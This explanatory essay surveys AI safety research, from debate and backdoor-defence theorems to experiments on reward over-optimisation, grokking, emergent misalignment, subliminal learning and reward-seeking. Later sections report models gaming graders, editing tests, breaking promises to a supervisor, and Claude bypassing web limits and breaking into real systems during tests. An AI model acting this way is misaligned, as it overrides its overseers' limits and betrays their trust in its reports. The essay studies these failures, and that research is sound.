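Debate between two AI systems, which Barnes tested with human debaters, began with a theorem. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei modeled the human judge as having little computing power and asked which questions such a judge could settle by listening to two much stronger debaters.

Computer scientists classify problems by what it takes to solve them. NP contains the problems for which a weak judge can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right hint. For a sudoku, the hint is the completed grid. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists expect it to be far larger than NP. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge who can handle problems in NP by listening to one adviser can handle everything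 in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters.

For example, suppose the question is whether the first player in a board game can force a win within 80 moves, and each position offers 30 choices. The game could go about 10¹¹⁸ ways, too many to check. But the judge can have one debater play the side that supposedly wins and the other play against it. If both play perfectly, the result of that single game answers the question, and the judge only has to check that up to 80 moves were legal and see who won.

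By 1981, computer scientists had already published the essential mathematical result behind this, which concerns machines that alternate between two players' choices. The 2018 paper added the idea of using it to train AI. The theorem also assumes perfect debaters, who may have to do an impossible amount of work to find their moves.

Barnes's dishonest debaters won with arguments so long that nobody could find the mistake. The theorem rules this out by assuming a perfect honest debater, who can find any mistake. A real debater might face 1,000 steps, know that at least one is false, and have no practical way to tell which. If the rules require picking a single step to challenge, a random choice may have only a one in a thousand chance of being right. Safety researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

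Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process with that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

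Instead of having to find the false step, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover has not established the claim. To win, the prover would have to identify a step where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with roughly as much computing power as a dishonest one uses.

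The main assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning often violate this assumption. If the estimator had given each step a probability of 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 steps are true would have been about 90%. An honest prover may therefore lose with a correct proof that is long and fragile. The prover then has to find a more stable argument for the same claim, such as one based on several separate lines of evidence, and nobody has shown that every important truth has such an argument.

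So far, debate theory has taught us little about learning algorithms. Its theorems describe what happens if both players play well, but they don't address whether training would produce such players. They also assume a judge who gets the simple questions right. Still, the 2025 protocol is a better example than singular learning theory of safety work that required new mathematics. People ran into the difficulty while trying to make supervision work, and the old theorem couldn't help because it assumed the difficulty would not arise.

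### Odds on unproved statements

Tests can miss very rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, studies whether someone could work out the odds of such a failure by examining a model's weights.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI studied an early form of this problem when they asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, for example, it seems sensible to give each possible value a 10% chance. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and a perfect reasoner would be certain of it.

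Garrabrant and colleagues' answer was logical induction, which Levine explains as a market where each statement has a price, like a stock, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices are acceptable if no trader with moderate computing power and a limited sum at risk can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices. This was an advance on an old philosophical problem, but the program is far too slow for practical use, and the theorem isn't about neural networks.

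In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC asked whether there is a general method for estimating a quantity from an incomplete argument. People do this informally by assuming that things are independent until they find a connection. To estimate how often two neurons fire together, one might multiply the fraction of the time that each one fires, then correct the estimate on discovering that both respond to the same word. ARC wants to turn this informal reasoning into a procedure that works on a network's weights.

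### Backdoors and learnability

ARC's clearest result about learning is in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program behave differently on one input, called the trigger. The paper uses backdoors as a stand-in for a model that behaves well in every test but would misbehave when given a signal that the tests are over.

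They set the problem up as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no and receives a randomly chosen input, called the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then gets the altered function and has to recognise the trigger when it appears as an input.

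With unlimited computing power on both sides, the outcome depends on the VC dimension, which learning theorists have used since the 1970s. The VC dimension, d, of a family of functions is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For example, the functions that label numbers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it have d = 1, because they can give one number either label but can't label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no". The VC dimension also governs how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the family. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win, in essence, when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

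They showed that, with realistic amounts of computing power, any family of functions that is easy to learn is also easy to defend. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a copy on its answers, and compares the two whenever a new input arrives. The random inputs almost certainly missed the trigger, so when the trigger arrives, the copy usually gives the answer from before the backdoor was added, and the disagreement exposes the trigger.

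A class of programs can be easier to defend against backdoors than to learn. Small decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, are an example. But if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no fast detector can work on every program, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general program too well for any fast defence to find. The implications for AI are less clear, because training isn't designed to hide anything, and a trained network may be much easier to inspect than a deliberately scrambled program.

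This theorem supports the basic-science argument better than anything else in this area of mathematics. The question came from a worry about deceptive models, and the answer depends on learnability even though the definition doesn't mention learning. Computer scientists who work on cryptography or learning theory could find it interesting without caring about superintelligence.

### Estimates without samples

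In May 2026 ARC also had results on actual networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. This works badly for rare events. If a model does something on one in a million inputs, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million inputs.

Sometimes a calculation can replace the samples. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the input follows a standard bell curve centred on zero, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need more than 20,000 inputs to get within about 1% of this. In a wide network, each neuron adds up so many signals that the total often roughly follows a bell curve. One can therefore calculate averages and spreads one layer at a time, with corrections where the totals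 don't follow a bell curve.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than Monte Carlo, both in theory and in experiments. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the simplest kind of neural network. The paper suggests that the method could eventually make training much more efficient where rare events account for most of the loss. The result is also a first piece of evidence for a broad 2025 conjecture by Neyman and colleagues at ARC that a method based on a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating what the network does.

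The result is limited to random networks, meaning networks that haven't been trained yet, where the weights are still random numbers and the assumption of independence works well. Training creates connections between weights, and those connections make a network useful and are what a safety researcher wants to know about. ARC has shown that its approach can win in the easiest case. Trained networks might only need more corrections, or they might need as many corrections as the facts they store.

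### Does theory ever lead?

Many people who build AI would say this effort is misdirected. In the 1980s some able researchers treated computer vision as a branch of applied mathematics, studying geometry and how images form. From 2012, neural networks trained on large collections of photographs outperformed most of what they had built. The main advances since have come from people who tried things and kept what worked, and theorists usually explained the results later, if at all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that machine learning reached its present abilities with "essentially no theoretical understanding" of how structure inside a network affects generalisation.

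One exception came in 2022, when Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI used a theory of infinitely wide networks to work out how to choose training settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one, which saves a great deal of expensive trial and error. Their work shows that mathematics about an unrealistic network can be useful for real ones, but they were trying to make training work better, not to answer a safety question.

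The usual reply is that an engineer who wants a more capable model can try ten ideas and keep the one that scores best, whereas nobody can score a model's behaviour in untested situations. That is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't make one possible. Levine's two-neuron problem shows how much of that theory is missing.

A fairer demand is that theorists predict something about a large model before anyone observes it. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale. They calculated which training pairs to change before retraining the model, and accuracy then moved in the directions they intended. They did not predict the 44-point drop on harmless requests and explained it only afterwards.

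## Experiments on learning that began as safety questions

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI studied how a chatbot's training goes wrong when the score it is trained on differs from what people want. They fitted a formula to what happened when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula still worked when they tried up to 60,000. Theorists of deep learning seldom manage to predict something about a language model before observing it. So far, people have learned more about real networks from experiments that grew out of safety worries like this one than from theorems, though some of the best-known experimental results still lack a good explanation.

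### Choosing the best of 60,000 answers

Training a chatbot against a reward model reinforces whatever answers the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. With enough training, the answers' scores keep rising while their quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Researchers had often seen this happen, but nobody had measured it carefully, because that would have required a huge number of human ratings.

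In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost by using a model in place of the people. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion weights, judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for checking. Then they optimised answers against a small reward model and used the gold one to measure how good the answers really were. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a request and a program keeps the one the small reward model scores highest.

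To measure how hard they had pushed, they used the KL divergence, which gives the distance between one set of probabilities and another. If the starting model gives answer x with probability q(x) and the optimised one gives it with probability p(x), then

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Take a model that has only two possible answers and gives each of them half the time. If optimisation makes it give one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing changes, the divergence is zero.

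With best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Rank the starting model's answers by the small reward model's score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. Picking the best of n makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is large near the top and tiny near the bottom. The divergence is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the answers picked, which works out at

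KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, R, followed a simple curve when they plotted it against d, the square root of the divergence:

R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the rate at which quality first improves, and β is the strength of the over-optimisation that later pulls it down. To find the best place to stop, write R as αd − βd². The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

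d = α/2β,

where the score is α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole gain has disappeared. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to pick from (n) | KL | d | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the answer picked from 60,000 is worse than the one picked from 10, even though it gets a higher score from the small reward model.

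Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d). It also moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the divergence is a poor way to compare training methods.

### What over-optimisation depends on

The numbers α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict roughly how good the answers would get at their best. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. More surprisingly, a bigger language model writing the answers did not exploit the flawed score much sooner. A model with 6 billion weights reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

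The fall in quality on the curve is also a clue to its cause. If the reward model's errors were ordinary random noise, picking a higher-scoring answer would still improve quality on average, though by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Reward models' bias towards long answers could arise in this way, if longer answers were always better in that data. This is a problem of generalisation, and it could affect any system that optimises against a learned score.

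The gold model stood in for human raters, so the experiment left out the errors human raters make. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own models were too weak to do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore also occurs outside the two-stage method that Gao and colleagues studied.

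They had not found an equally tidy rule for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supplies one, in which performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the engineers allow. The researchers derived this as an upper limit and proved that a suitable procedure reaches it. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also shows how expensive the problem is to fix with data. When the comparisons are the limit, doubling performance means making log M four times as large, which takes someone from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

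### A network that adds on a clock

Some safety researchers worry that a dangerous ability could appear suddenly in training, after every earlier test had found nothing. In January 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a small example of this pattern. Their networks memorised the training examples, failed on all others for a long time, and then quite abruptly began to get those right. They called this grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

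Their network, a one-layer transformer, learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It had memorised those after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it kept failing the other questions for thousands more passes before mastering them by about the 14,000th.

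Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network did the sum with trigonometry. It turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represented the angle by its sine and cosine. School identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

then give the sine and cosine of the combined angle. For every possible answer c, the network computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

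One angle isn't enough in practice. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore used several values of k and added up the results. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, the right answer scores 5 and a neighbouring answer scores about −2. To confirm that the network worked this way, the researchers deleted parts of its calculation. Removing the few frequencies it used ruined its answers, while removing the others did no harm.

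### Why the network improved so late

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. The trigonometric method had begun to form soon after the network memorised its examples, and it grew steadily for thousands of passes while the test results did not improve. The results improved suddenly at the end, when the network discarded the memorised answers that had been interfering.

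The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than learning one method that covers them all. Once the network had learned both, weight decay favoured the general method and gradually removed the memorised answers. In their set-up, Nanda and colleagues did not see the late improvement in networks trained without weight decay or anything similar.

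Other people could use this explanation to make predictions. Later in 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that memorising becomes less efficient as the data grow, while the general method stays equally efficient. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore be more efficient. They predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if they continued its training on too few examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

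The work has limited use as an early warning for dangerous abilities. Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they already knew what the finished network would do. Someone watching for an unknown ability would not know what to measure. The algorithm also isn't universal, since Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to the network's design led it to add by a different geometrical method. Still, people had long debated whether anyone could recover an exact algorithm from trained weights, and Nanda and colleagues recovered one that nobody had programmed or guessed in advance.

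### Insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found their best-known result by accident. They were studying whether a language model can describe habits it acquired in training, which matters for safety because such a model might report its own faults. One of their models had learned to write insecure code, and when they asked it about itself, its answers were alarming. They investigated and published *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025.

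In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

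The controls are the best part of the study, because they rule out several easy explanations.

| Training data | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secure code for the same kind of request | No broad misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, say for a class on security | No broad misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | The model complied more often but rarely volunteered hostile views |
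| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase is present | Misalignment almost only when the trigger is present |

The comparison with the security class matters most because the code was the same, so the code alone can't be the cause. The difference was in what the code implied about the assistant, which was helping a student in one case and quietly harming a customer in the other. The trigger is worrying because a tester who didn't know it would have found almost nothing wrong.

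Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find a set of possible results that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising, so these findings were not already common knowledge in the field.

### Explanations of emergent misalignment

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Further training on harmful code then makes the malicious characters more prominent, because that is an easy way to make the model more likely to write such code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in June 2025. Using a method that splits a model's internal activity into features, they found one associated with morally dubious characters in the training text that grew stronger in misaligned models.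 Strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it improved a misaligned model's behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why training a model to write bad code also changes its behaviour on other subjects, using models trained on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine, they had to penalise it for changing on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general solution, which lowered the loss more for a given change in the weights and survived small disturbances better. As with grokking, gradient descent seems to have favoured whichever solution used the weights more efficiently, though here, unlike in the clock network, that wasn't the solution people wanted.

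Reward hacking can have the same effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Betley's control with the security class suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this occasion. Cheating then implies less about the model's character, and the bad behaviour spreads less. However, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies can leave the misalignment hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

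This is a good partial explanation. Researchers know some of the internal features involved and can strengthen or weaken the effect. But nobody can calculate from a new set of training examples what share of the model's later answers will be misaligned.

### Owls in the numbers

AI companies often train one model on text another model wrote, after filtering out anything objectionable. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues asked whether an unwanted trait could get past the filter.

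Researchers told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A program threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. Its answer was "owl" about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a copy that had received no instruction about owls produced no such change.

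Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal model's numbers.

The lists of numbers carried information about the teacher's weights, which only a student with almost the same weights could pick up. The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different starting models, though any capable model should have been able to learn from the numbers if they had contained a hidden code for owls. It also vanished when the researchers put the numbers in the student's prompt instead of training it on them.

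### The theorem behind subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting model matters. Let teacher and student begin with identical weights, and let the teacher take one small training step, t, towards loving owls. For an input x, let J be the table of numbers that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's output on x then changes by about J·t. When the student trains to copy the teacher's output on x, gradient descent gives it a step s that is proportional to Jᵀ(J·t). To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them together:

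s · t ∝ (J·t) · (J·t) = |J·t|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, a small enough step by the student will increase the student's preference too, or at worst leave it unchanged. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from t, and the argument fails.

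In a small experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that had no meaning. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to copy only those three outputs, and only on images of random noise. The second network recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, where guessing would get 10%. A network with different starting weights learned nothing useful from the same training.

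The theorem doesn't establish how strong the effect will be, since |J·t|² could be tiny. It also covers only a single small step in which the student copies the teacher's full output, whereas real students take thousands of steps and train only on the numbers the teacher sampled. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later in 2025 that most of the transfer came from a small share of the numbers, at places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. They also found that rewording the prompts was often enough to suppress the effect. A company could therefore probably reduce the risk by rewording its data or using a teacher from another model family. Even so, what a network learns from an example depends on the network's weights as well as on the example.

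### Models that aim at the grader

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training pushes a model towards a flawed score. A different worry is that the model might learn to aim at the score itself. A model that does whatever its grader (the program that scores it) rewards can look just like one that does what its developers want, much as Hoogland's two models had identical training records.

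Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy reads that the automatic graders reward a certain style of programming and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. Both then do ordinary programming tasks. If f is the style in question, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

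grader gap = rate of f (G likes f, D dislikes it) − rate of f (G dislikes f, D likes it).

A model that cares only about users would have a negative gap, and a model that follows the grader would have a positive one.

The comparison requires teaching models what both the grader and the user want. In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's preferences, and the models generalised them to everyone else. A model that wrote in the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please the user. The researchers also had a reason to keep the grader's wishes out of the prompt, since a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

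To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that the training had not worked very well on this model.

### The o3 training run

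Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

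One experiment tested a model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the invented documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The documents that changed its behaviour were the ones that led it to believe honesty would be rewarded, after which it kept its promise nine times out of ten. That is good behaviour, but it depends on a belief about the grader and could disappear if the model lost that belief.

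Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had trained two models on programming tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. On one programming style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Because the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, the training seems to have taught them something more general than those tricks.

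The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and not finding the effect. This result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a failure on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up is poor. Olmo's training may also differ from o3's in ways that matter. Until someone finds the effect in a second full training run, it is safest not to generalize it beyond o3.

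### Why a trait spreads

A theory of reinforcement learning should predict which models will come to seek reward. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood propose a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. They report that the framework agrees with measurements from several kinds of training. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

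*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, had proposed a similar hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end of sufficiently varied training.

A simplified calculation, which comes from neither work, shows how this could happen. If each round of training in which a strategy succeeds makes it 1% more common relative to the rest, a strategy that succeeds in every environment, such as reward-seeking, becomes about 21,000 times as common after 1,000 rounds. A trick that works in only one of ten environments gains from 100 of those rounds and becomes 2.7 times as common. Reward-seeking could therefore start out 1,000 times rarer than the trick and finish nearly eight times as common. With a single environment, both would gain equally, and reward-seeking would stay 1,000 times rarer.

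The same arithmetic favours any strategy that works everywhere, including honestly doing what the user asked. Variety helps both strategies, so which one wins depends on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want and on how common each strategy was at the start. Developers can influence both factors, so if the framework holds up, it would give them something practical to measure.

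### Laws, explanations and observations

Of these results, only the over-optimisation curves deserve to be called laws. They predict values outside the range used to fit them, but researchers must measure their constants again for each new set-up, and nobody has tested them on a model that tries to deceive its reward model.

The account of grokking is the most complete because it explains both the algorithm and the timing, and it led to a new prediction that came true, but it applies to networks that are tiny by commercial standards. A theorem explains the most puzzling feature of subliminal learning, the need for a shared starting model, but it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

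Emergent misalignment is well established but only partly explained. Several groups have reproduced it and can control it, but they find out how misaligned a model will be only by training it and then questioning it. Reward-seeking in o3 is still only a striking observation. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework could make it more than that if someone used the framework to forecast the grader gap in a new training run and the forecast was correct.

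## Whether findings carry over to stronger systems

A well-tested finding about today's networks might not hold for a far stronger system. Gao and colleagues, for example, fitted their over-optimisation curves to models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. If stronger systems behave differently, much of the early safety work will have been wasted, at least for its original purpose. Nobody can test this directly until such systems exist. For now, the only evidence is indirect and comes from how close present systems have come to them and what happened to older safety ideas when language models arrived.

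### How close AI has come

Superintelligence still does not exist in December 2026, and neither does AGI by a demanding definition, but AI has quickly moved closer to both. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

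The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, though the leading models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

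A more serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers represent other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, that its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared one extrapolation of METR's data with figures for OpenAI's models on real work inside the company. For September, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of nearly 27 hours at an 80% success rate, while the internal figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

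In 2015 Ng said evil AI was hundreds of years away, or maybe thousands. Eleven years later, models complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days. For evil AI to still be centuries away, progress would have to stall soon and stay stalled for generations. Ng has more recently said that AI able to do any intellectual task is decades away. That view is easier to defend, and the poor results on judgement are probably the best evidence for it.

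### Unintended actions on real systems

Critics can now less easily claim that no system behaves dangerously and that researchers therefore have nothing to observe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude, working on real websites, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

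Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet on in a separate test. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond that exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

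None of this looks much like an attempt to seize power. The testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that in its four incidents Claude kept working on the exercise it had been given, apart from sometimes trying to end the task, and never hid what it had done. Such incidents seem to be rare. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. So researchers now have real misbehaviour to study, but only of a limited kind, and much of it happened in tests that asked for an attack.

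### What became of four early ideas

The transformer appeared in 2017, and chatbots built on it reached the public five years later. The ideas safety researchers held before 2020 are therefore a rough test of whether their work still applies when the design of AI changes.

| Idea | What it assumes | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will game their reward | The system learns from an imperfect score | Common in language models, with no reliable cure |
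| People can train AI by comparing its outputs | The system learns from a score, and people can judge its work | Standard for chatbots, doubtful for superhuman work |
| Ideal rational agents are a good model of advanced AI | Advanced AI reasons almost perfectly | Little use so far in building or testing real models |
| Advanced AI will maximise one fixed goal | The system has a single, stable goal | A poor description of present models, untested for superintelligence |

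Reward gaming is the clearest example of a finding that carried over to stronger systems. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 using an imaginary office-cleaning robot that covers up messes. By May 2025 it was a routine part of safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes it among the specific risks that the company evaluated. That summer METR had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A programming model that edits the tests it is supposed to pass is doing roughly what the imaginary robot did. In the ten years since the problem was described, developers have found ways to detect and reduce it, but they have not eliminated it.

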